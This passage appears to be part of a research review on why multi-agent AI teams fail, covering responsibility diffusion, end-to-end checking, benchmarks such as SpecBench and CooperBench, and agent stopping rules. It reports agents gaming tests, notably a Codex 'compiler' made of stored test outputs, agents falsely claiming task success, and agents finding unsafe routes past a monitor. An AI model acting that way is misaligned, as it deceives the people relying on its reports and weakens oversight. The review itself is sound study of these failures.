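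All three tasks contain goals that conflict by design, so the experiments measure how teams choose between requirements that they cannot all meet. Most requests to an agent team do not force such a choice. A team that sacrifices a safety target to meet a budget may be less prone to forget a requirement that it could satisfy without giving up another. The experiments also use the single agent's choice as the standard for a correct one, which is reasonable for missed sepsis cases but not neutral.

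*Aligning AI Teams* used only models from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. Shen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini, and found no consistent gap between teams and single agents. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models avoid the problem, because GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone and GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged in the recommender task, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict how the same team will do on another.

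### What simulated bystanders can show

If agents put in less effort because they expect others to check, merely mentioning other agents might make a model careless. Shehata and Li (2026) tested this in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, using 22,500 runs with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a long system log. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. The text around the task came from three well-known benchmarks, but the researchers did not use the benchmarks' questions.

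The other agents existed only as a description in the prompt. In some runs, the prompt described one named auditor who would evaluate the model's answer and correct any errors. In others, it described two, three or five auditors who would do the same and had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

A single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. But when the prompt described two auditors who agreed on the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the software texts fell from 100% to 23%, and Gemini's fell to 59% on two of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

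These results look more like conformity than diffusion of responsibility. The runs with one auditor are the closest test of whether a model works less carefully when someone else is due to check, and mostly it did not. The runs with two or more auditors always included the false consensus, so they cannot separate its effect from that of having more bystanders. Accuracy also did not keep falling as the group grew. In five of the six combinations that involved GPT-5.4 or Gemini, it was lowest with two auditors and then recovered, although the mix of auditors changed as well as the number.

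Shehata and Li defend the simulation by arguing that agents in a real team also meet one another only as text. That is a fair point about how a model responds when told that others agree. But their task has one model answering one question, with no work to divide or combine, so it cannot show whether a real team would fail to check the finished product. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the auditors' wrong answer in the simulation, yet teams of Sonnet 4.6 agents still scored 12 to 17 points lower than a single agent on the news recommender.

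### Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines diffusion of responsibility formally. It represents a decision as a tree in which agents move in turn and each knows all earlier moves. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. Both could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure.

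Their main theorem is that any procedure of this kind that rules out diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path through the tree reaches a point where one agent alone can bring about any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them has that power from the start.

Responsibility is diffuse when more than one agent could have prevented an outcome, and there is a responsibility gap when no single agent could have. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates both with a dance team that must present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own costumes in three colours. If they choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man can match her, so responsibility for a mismatch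 is diffuse. If Ann chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, so only she is responsible for a mismatch.

The example suggests why it might help to have one agent act last with the power to fix problems. If each coder may change only its own module, the team could have a responsibility gap whenever a repair requires changes to two modules. Letting all eight coders repair anything may replace the gap with diffusion. Still, the theorem does not directly cover these teams, because their agents work concurrently and do not see everything the others have done. Srinivasan and colleagues add that the theorem does not predict their findings, because it concerns who could have prevented an outcome, whereas they measure whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

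### Two objections to appointing an owner

One objection is that an agent that keeps to its assigned module is doing what it should, and Srinivasan and colleagues largely accept this. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can cause new harm. If the objection is right, the fault lies in how the coordinator divided the work. Appointing a lead does not require any agent to exceed its instructions, because the lead's instructions cover the whole system and the other coders can carry on with their modules.

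In an early design at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, agents of equal status chose their own tasks through a shared file (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). They tended to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for hard problems or for making the product work from end to end. Cursor replaced this design with planners that create tasks, workers that each concentrate on one task, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. The new design solved most of the coordination problems and kept hundreds of agents working for about a week on a web browser of more than a million lines of code. This is a company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, and Cursor changed several things at once.

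The other objection is that a single owner is a single point of failure. If the lead misunderstands the objective or skips the check, nobody else may notice. The lead did sometimes fail in the sepsis experiment, where having one brought no gain with Opus 4.1 and closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.7. A written specification provides some protection because it reaches every coder even if the lead does a poor job. On sepsis, the 10th percentile safety score of teams with both a lead and a written specification, which only the worst tenth of their runs fall below, was also within the single agents' range. One would expect a lower score if these teams were fragile. The lead is still not an independent judge, because it was also one of the eight coders who built the system.

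An owner can also slow a team down. Cursor tried an integrator, an agent responsible for quality control and for resolving conflicts between workers' changes. Lin reports that the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved. Cursor dropped it but kept the judge, another agent. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a short note on Lin's post, Willison (2026) describes the judge's job as deciding whether the project was complete.

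## Why parts that pass their checks can form a whole that fails

A team needs an owner for the finished product because sound parts don't always make a sound whole. Network engineers and software testers explained why in the 1980s, and their reasons also apply to agent teams.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered a program that must copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The program reads the file from A's disk, splits it into packets, sends them across a network, reassembles the data on B and writes the file to B's disk. A's disk may return wrong data, a program may make a mistake while copying data within memory, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

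One remedy is to make each step more reliable. The network can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to every packet and resend any packet whose data no longer match it. But this protects the data only while they travel. Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend that B read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum for the whole file and send it to A for comparison with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, the program starts the transfer again. This check covers every step, including those that nobody thought to protect.

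A network at M.I.T. used a packet checksum on each hop between gateways, the machines that pass data from one local network to the next. Application programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input to its output. Every hop could still pass its check because the damage happened between hops. Some of an operating system's source files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

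The one-month limit in the slide example likewise disappears at a step that no check covers. For an agent team, the two ends are the user's request and the final state, so a check has to compare them to cover everything in between.

Delivery confirmations have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned one to the sender whenever it delivered a message. Saltzer and colleagues note that these confirmations were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Similarly, a subagent's confirmation that it sent its findings does not show whether the coordinator used them.

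Checks on the parts are still useful because they make the final check fail less often, although they cannot replace it. If a network drops one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. A program that checked only at the end would have to keep restarting the transfer. Saltzer and colleagues justify lower-level checks as a way to reduce retries. That justification is stronger for agents, since repeating a whole run takes far more work than resending a packet.

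Saltzer and colleagues call their end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. For agent teams, it establishes where the last check belongs but not what to check against. A file transfer program can compare the copy with the original, but an agent team has no perfect reference for checking whether its result satisfies a user's request.

### Why testing each part well is not enough

Testing each part adequately may not be enough to test the whole. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposes eight axioms that any rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. The last axiom, anticomposition, concerns a program P whose output becomes the input of a program Q. It holds that for some P and Q, a set of inputs can test P adequately, and P's outputs on that set can test Q adequately, while the same inputs do not adequately test P and Q run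 together.

For example, suppose P takes $10 off the price for members of a shop's loyalty scheme, and Q takes $10 off any price above $50. A member's $40 order gets only P's discount, and a non-member's $60 order gets only Q's, so these two orders test each program both giving and withholding its discount. But neither order gets both discounts, as a member's $70 order would. If the shop allows only one discount per order, that member pays too little, even though P and Q each do exactly what their descriptions require.

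Weyuker's own example also uses two programs with one decision each, but the combinations her tests miss can never occur, so the example illustrates the logical point without containing a bug. The axiom is only a claim that such pairs exist, and some programs do combine without trouble.

Branch coverage, a common measure of testing, misses this problem because it only measures whether every outcome of every decision in the program has occurred at least once. The two orders achieve 100% branch coverage of the combined shop program, and Weyuker notes that branch coverage does not satisfy anticomposition. Eight decisions in a row can have up to 2⁸ = 256 combinations of outcomes, yet two well-chosen tests may be enough for 100% coverage.

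Weyuker also argues the converse, that tests can be adequate for a whole program without being adequate for its parts. Her example is a sorting routine inside a program that only supplies it with data already in order. Such a program could pass its acceptance tests indefinitely, and the routine might still fail as soon as somebody used it elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of eight parts

Suppose that eight agents each deliver a correct part 95% of the time, and that the product works only if all eight parts are correct. If their errors are independent, the product works with probability

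0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

Now suppose instead that all eight parts are perfect, but any two of them may fit together badly. Eight parts form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a fault, the probability that everything fits is

0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.75.

With both kinds of fault, the product works only about half the time. Component checks can reduce only the faults within parts. If they catch nine out of ten of these errors, each part is right 99.5% of the time and all eight are right 96% of the time, but the product still works only 73% of the time because of the faults between parts. Those faults also increase faster than team size. Sixteen parts form 120 pairs, and the probability that every pair fits drops to 30%.

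The assumption most likely to fail is that agents make errors independently. Agents that run on the same model and read the same plan tend to make the same mistakes. For a given error rate per part, this raises the chance that all the parts are right together. If each of eight agents fails in 5% of runs, that chance ranges from 60% if no two ever fail in the same run to 95% if they always fail together. But a reviewer running on the same model may miss the errors that the agents make.

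Not all parts interact, either. An assembly line of eight roles has only seven direct handovers, and if each has a 1% chance of failing, all seven would succeed 93% of the time. A later agent may also repair an earlier agent's error. But some faults appear only when three or more parts interact, and the calculation leaves out any requirement that no part is responsible for, such as the limit on misinformation in the news recommender. The figures show how quickly small risks accumulate, but they don't predict the failure rate of any particular team.

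### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996, because of a unit that had passed its own tests. The unit measured the rocket's position and movement, using software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software failed while converting a value related to horizontal motion into an integer. The programmers had left this conversion unprotected because they believed the value would stay within safe limits. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) reports that the active unit and its backup failed simultaneously. Both ran the same software, so the backup offered no protection against a fault in the software's design.

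The supplier had tested the measuring unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers simulated complete flights many times with much of the real equipment connected, but they used software in place of the two measuring units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that it was risky to treat the unit as validated just because it had qualified on its own or had worked on Ariane 4. A ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

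### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often software written by coding agents works feature by feature but fails when the features have to work together. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

The agent receives a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which cover a single feature. It can run these tests and revise its code repeatedly. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups one at a time, while a hidden test can require all three in a single query. Tasks have an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. According to the specification, people will use the features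 in combination, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so an agent could in principle pass both too.

The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, three programs that let a language model write and run code. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. Nearly all the models got almost perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three search strategies that guided its revisions. Weaker models had larger gaps, and more rounds of revision did not reliably reduce the gaps.

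The gap also grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues give the increase as 28 points without mentioning that it refers to the worst runs. The average gap also grew, but program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). They point out that some short programs contain difficult interactions and some long ones divide neatly into modules.

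### Reward hacking or inability to integrate

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the aim behind it. They argue that an agent that passes only the visible tests must have gamed them, because the specification requires every combination in the hidden tests. But an agent that honestly tried to build a working database and failed would leave the same gap.

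Some runs clearly involved gaming the tests. In the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up the answers instead of compiling, and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had produced a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

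But such exploits were rare. In the most common failure, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and never built what the pieces needed to share. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping could not find columns that the code for joining had created. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

In their most informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could integrate features but had no incentive to, the gap between visible and hidden test scores should have closed. In the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to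 implement.

The database result therefore suggests a missing incentive, while the compiler result suggests a missing ability. The weaker models' larger gaps are also consistent with missing ability. The table of stored answers is reward hacking, but "failure to integrate" would describe most of the gap more accurately. The distinction matters for the remedy, since extra visible tests can supply an incentive but not an ability. It matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the software, because in both cases the product does not work even though the tests of single features pass.

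SpecBench tests coding agents, not teams with divided roles, so its results show that faults between parts can arise even without a division of labour. One case study in the paper, of a 186,000-line C compiler, comes closer to a team. According to the title of the developer's account, a team of parallel Claude agents built the compiler. They worked under human supervision and tested it on a public collection of more than 900 C programs, all of which it passes.

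On SpecBench this compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, against a median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task. It handled over 97% of the valid programs in the hidden tests correctly. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, and the public collection never tests whether a compiler rejects these. The comparison favors the compiler somewhat, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from that same collection. Even so, the case suggests that testing with realistic programs can produce features that work together, but does not improve behavior the tests omit.

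### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of cooperating agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents must add different features to the same codebase. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, but it can message the other agent at any time. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of them. They also overlap, and in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged. When both agents have finished, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the result, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

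Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. Khatua and colleagues found that the pairs' success rate was lower than that of a single agent adding both features, by around 50% for the leading models and 30% on average across the five models they tested. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Letting the agents exchange messages substantially reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. A clean merge, like a passed interface check, shows that the parts fit together, but the program may still do the wrong thing, which is why it also needs an acceptance test. Khatua and colleagues found that agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about where they would make changes, and misjudged what their partners were doing. In rare cases, pairs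 succeeded by agreeing on a clear division of roles or of the code.

The benchmark merges the changes only after both agents have stopped, so neither agent can test the combined program. CooperBench therefore measures well what happens when a team has no integration stage, but it doesn't measure how much one would help. The models date from 2025, so the 25% figure is probably out of date. The comparison with a single agent is more informative because it holds the model and the amount of work constant.

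### Contracts between parts

Engineers can sometimes prove something about a whole from checks on its parts, provided that they state exactly what each part needs from the others. The method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract, made up of an assumption A about what the part receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers whenever A holds. If one part has the contract (A₁, G₁), the next has (A₂, G₂), and

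G₁ implies A₂,

then the two in sequence satisfy the contract (A₁, G₂). For any input that meets A₁, the final output meets G₂, and nobody has to run the two parts together to know it.

In the shop example, suppose the owner wants Q to guarantee that no order gets more than one discount. Q can guarantee this only if the orders it receives have not already been discounted. P does not guarantee that, so the proof fails, which reveals the fault before any customer places an order. On Ariane 5, the unprotected conversion relied on an assumption about the rocket's motion that the unit's specification did not state. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of such limits, which would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

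For an agent team, contracts could in principle prove that a report cites only documents the search agent retrieved, or that no payment goes out without an approval, but not that the user wanted that report. Even these proofs are hard to get, first because the contracts must be written in a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe agent behaviour. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A proof based on a wrong translation is worse than no proof, because it gives people confidence in a property nobody asked for.

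Some goals cannot be translated into checks at all. Mirto and colleagues give the example of "escalate appropriately", since what counts as appropriate depends on the situation and on what happens later. They also describe a "decomposition mismatch" between classical testing and agents, which often fail in the coordination between planner, memory, tools and users, where the possible interactions are hard to list. Of the 262 papers they collected, 105 mainly concern how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 concern whether a system remains valid over time. A single reviewer selected the papers, and Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies.

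A contract can also fail because its assumption stops being true while an agent is working. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. It followed its instructions, the record stored both dates correctly, and no component reported an error, but the user has a ticket for the wrong day.

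In sessions with GPT-4o, Khan found that agents acted on this kind of outdated information at a rate of 1% on one type of task, 35% on another and 100% on a third. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce those results, so the figures do not indicate how common the problem is in practice. Related faults do occur in deployed software. Khan reproduced a fault that makes one update silently overwrite another in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

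Khan also used an automated proof checker to verify that two remedies prevent the error. One locks the information an agent has read until the agent finishes. The other lets agents work freely but rejects an agent's result if the information it relied on has since changed. Rejecting outdated results increased token use by about 8% on one type of task, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude.

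The proofs concern the program that manages the shared record and assume that the model is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Khan acknowledges that language models in ordinary use do not behave that way. Contracts therefore seem most promising for the conventional software around the agents. They can ensure that the booking agent has the current date, but not that it picks a sensible flight.

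Enforcing rules at every step has not reliably produced good results for whole tasks either. In one study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their review's main findings as very low. The result is still a reason not to judge a task by the share of its steps that pass.

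### When local checks are enough

In the strongest counterexample, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that their system, MAKER, had solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in more than a million steps without an error. The puzzle requires moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model handled a single move, and MAKER had several calls vote on each move.

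Voting of this kind can be remarkably effective. Suppose that a model chooses the right move 99.8% of the time. Without a vote, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Now suppose that the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of the other. If p is the probability of a correct vote and all wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

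1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

With p = 0.998 and k = 3, this is about 8 in a billion, and the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across votes. If the model made the same error every time it saw a particular position, more votes would not correct it.

In the puzzle, correct steps are guaranteed to add up to a correct result, which is not true of most agent tasks. Mathematicians have proved that a known procedure solves it, and the researchers gave the model a strategy to follow. The position of the discs contains everything that matters about the earlier moves, and each position in the procedure has one right next move. Checking each move is enough because the procedure as a whole has already been proved correct. Nobody has a comparable proof for dividing up the work on a news recommender or a database.

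In some practical tasks, the parts are nearly independent. When Anthropic's agents looked up the board members of technology companies, an error about one company did not affect the answer for another, so it would make sense to check each company separately. Someone still has to check that the list of companies is complete, which no check on a single company can show.

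## How a system decides that it has finished

A system checks the whole product at the end, so it must first decide that it has finished. Usually a language model makes that decision. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked up how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue or stop. In 13, the framework acts on a signal that the model generates. In three, ordinary program code decides, for instance by counting rounds. The documentation of the last, CrewAI, gives a maximum number of rounds but does not explain how a run normally ends. The researchers picked the frameworks for coverage and not at random, so the proportions may not hold for agent software in general.

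### Five kinds of stopping rule

A system can stop when one agent signals that the task is done, when several agents agree that it is, when the task queue is empty, when it reaches a step or time limit, or when an outside test passes. Many systems combine two or more of these conditions.

An agent can signal that a task is done in several ways. CAMEL, a framework for conversations between agents, searches messages for a fixed phrase. In smolagents, from Hugging Face, the agent submits its final answer by calling a special tool. The agent toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic end a run when the model replies with only text and no tool requests.

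All of these fail when the model misjudges the state of the work. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to bring a connection up to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the agent called the "done" tool and the program stopped. Runs that ended this way scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks with GPT-4.1 and on 30 of 114 with GPT-5.5. Some of those agents may have been giving up, so a zero score does not prove that the model believed it had succeeded.

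A system that stops whenever the model requests no tool will also end a run when the model has only paused to explain its next step. OpenHands, a coding agent, records such a run as finished, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. When Wang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

Agreement among agents helps only if they make different mistakes. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents often agreed too early on a wrong answer. Agents can also agree about the wrong thing. Eight coding agents can each confirm that their own module is ready without confirming that the whole program works.

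An empty task queue shows that no listed task is waiting. It doesn't show whether the system has met a requirement that the coordinator never listed, such as the limit on misinformation in the news recommender. The queue may also be empty briefly while an agent works on a task that will create new ones.

A limit on steps or time guarantees that a run ends but gives no information about the work. Defaults range from 5 rounds in one part of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel to 500 in OpenHands. Agents can also behave differently as they approach a limit. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Anthropic responded by resetting the context, but warns that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve.

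Only the outside test examines the work itself. If it covers too little, bad work can pass, as when Codex passed SpecBench's visible compiler tests with stored answers. If it is too strict or wrong, a team with a good product cannot stop until its budget runs out.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give a formal condition for premature termination as part of AgentScope, a tool that diagnoses failures from traces. In plain symbols, a run has ended prematurely if

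not goalMet(o, R(H)).

Here H is the whole conversation history, R(H) is the set of end requirements the tool extracts from it, and o is the agent's last output. The function goalMet is usually a language model that judges whether o satisfies R(H).

The condition is useful because it compares the ending with requirements stated earlier in the run. However, goalMet checks the last output, not the final state, so a convincing message about a flight that nobody booked could pass. The condition identifies any run that ended without the required output, including one where the agent worked until its budget ran out or honestly reported that the task was impossible.

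The opposite failure, which Bi and colleagues call "termination miss", is continuing after the work is complete. Their formal test checks whether the agent kept reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer, so it misses an agent that completes the work but never announces it. Continuing wastes money, and any further edit can break something that worked.

Systems vary greatly in which of the two failures is more common. In the MAST runs with Qwen, MetaGPT often stopped too early, while ChatDev nearly always failed to recognise that it could stop. The two systems differ in many ways, but a small calculation shows why a stopping rule that reduces one failure tends to increase the other.

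Suppose a task needs six rounds of work and the budget allows seven. After each round, the program asks an agent whether the work is finished. The agent answers yes 10% of the time when the work is unfinished and 80% of the time when it is finished. The program can therefore stop too early after any of the first five rounds, or correctly after the sixth or seventh. It could instead require two or three agents to agree. If their errors are independent, the runs end as follows.

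| Agents that must agree | Stops too early | Finishes but does not stop | Stops once finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 2% | 57% |
| Two | 5% | 12% | 83% |
| Three | 0.5% | 24% | 76% |

The second vote removes most of the early stops. The third removes nearly all the rest, but it leaves so many finished runs unrecognised that the overall result is worse than with two votes. A better-informed check helps more than a third vote. If a single check wrongly returned yes 2% of the time and rightly returned yes 95% of the time, 90% of the runs would stop only after finishing.

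The best rule also depends on the consequences of stopping too late or too early. Working too long on a research report wastes some tokens, while stopping early on a payment system may leave customers unpaid.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

Most benchmarks give one score per task, which hides whether an agent failed to do the work or failed to recognise that it was done. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Done, But Not Sure*. They placed agents in simulated houses and gave them 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object, turning on a lamp or moving something into a container. The agents saw only a first-person picture at each step, and nothing told them whether an action had worked. They had 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and were supposed to end with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open".

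A program then compared the report with the hidden state of the house and gave two scores. W is 1 if the goal holds at the end, and B is 1 if the goal holds and the agent also ended with a correct report. W − B therefore measures how often an agent reached the goal without correctly reporting it. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 1,000, for four of the models.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | False reports of success | Reached, but no report |
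|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 225 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 650 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 153 | 166 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 49 | 201 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL3.5-38B have similar B scores but opposite problems. Claude claimed success on 650 tasks, far more than it completed. InternVL rarely made a false claim, but half the time it reached the goal, it kept moving until it ran out of steps. A rule that made it harder to stop would help with Claude's false claims but worsen InternVL's failure to stop.

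B alone is a poor guide for choosing a stopping rule. Chen and colleagues calculated that if every run had ended with a report of success, InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though about 600 of those reports would have been false.

Across the ten models the researchers analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress on the task. It had not moved closer to the target, changed anything relevant or met any other part of the goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models either misjudged what they saw or used the success report as a default way to exit, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In both cases, a very simple outside check that compares the state before and after the run would catch many of these false reports.

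The researchers then gave the agents two extra signals after each action, indicating whether an object was too far away or a path was blocked. Neither revealed whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23.0 percentage points, but runs that ended without a report rose by 8.5 points and B rose by only 0.9. Many of its premature claims seem to have become failures to finish or to report. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, false reports and missing reports both fell, and B rose by 13.0 points. The trade-off between false and missing reports is therefore avoidable, at least for a model whose reports already match the state of the task fairly closely.

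### False claims with newer models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. The agents wrote and revised programs that controlled the robot. To finish, an agent called a "done" tool with a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program then checked the outcome, and the agent was not shown the result. The study covered nine combinations of a model and a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), with three attempts per task.

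The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex CLI, succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. The table shows how the failed attempts ended for the three combinations that the paper analyses most closely.

| Configuration | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own harness | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
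| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

The difference between the two Claude rows comes from the budget, not from Claude Code making the model more honest about failure. In these three configurations, every attempt that ended without a claim had reached a limit on tool calls or robot time. When Claude failed and did make a claim, it claimed success in 13 of 27 attempts with the benchmark's harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, or 48% in both cases. A tight limit can lower the rate of false claims by cutting agents off before they make one.

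How often a claim of success is wrong matters more to someone who receives the work. GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 3 of 57 claims, Claude with the benchmark's harness in 13 of 49, and Claude with Claude Code in 11 of 41. These numbers are small and come from repeated attempts at the same 25 tasks, so the differences between configurations are uncertain.

Four of Claude's successful attempts reached a limit before the agent had made any claim, so a system that discarded every such run would have lost these successes. With Claude Sonnet 5, 69 of 75 attempts ended at a limit without a claim. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep missing claims separate from wrong ones.

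### Progress reports during the work

A coordinator also needs to know about progress before a task ends, for instance to decide whether a subagent needs more time. Wang and colleagues tested progress reporting on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. They asked the agent to end every message with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated environment.

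On the telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but only 6% and 12% of the time in between. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags were for a stage the agent had already left. The rest marked the task complete too early.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. It identified the stage correctly every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after completion, when it always erred by naming an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also less accurate at the end. Excluding tasks that the agent had to pass to a human, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer had written something like "thanks" or "it works" (0 of 42 cases). Wang and colleagues detected such messages by keyword and do not claim that the messages caused the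 model to report completion. If the model does wait for confirmation, it may wait a long time in a team where no agent is responsible for confirming that the task is done.

GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its replies in a data format that the researchers' program was not written to handle. All 1,091 of its tags were invalid under a strict reading, and the figures above come from a second reading that removed the wrapper. A stopping rule that searches for an exact phrase could fail in the same way even when the model correctly reports its status.

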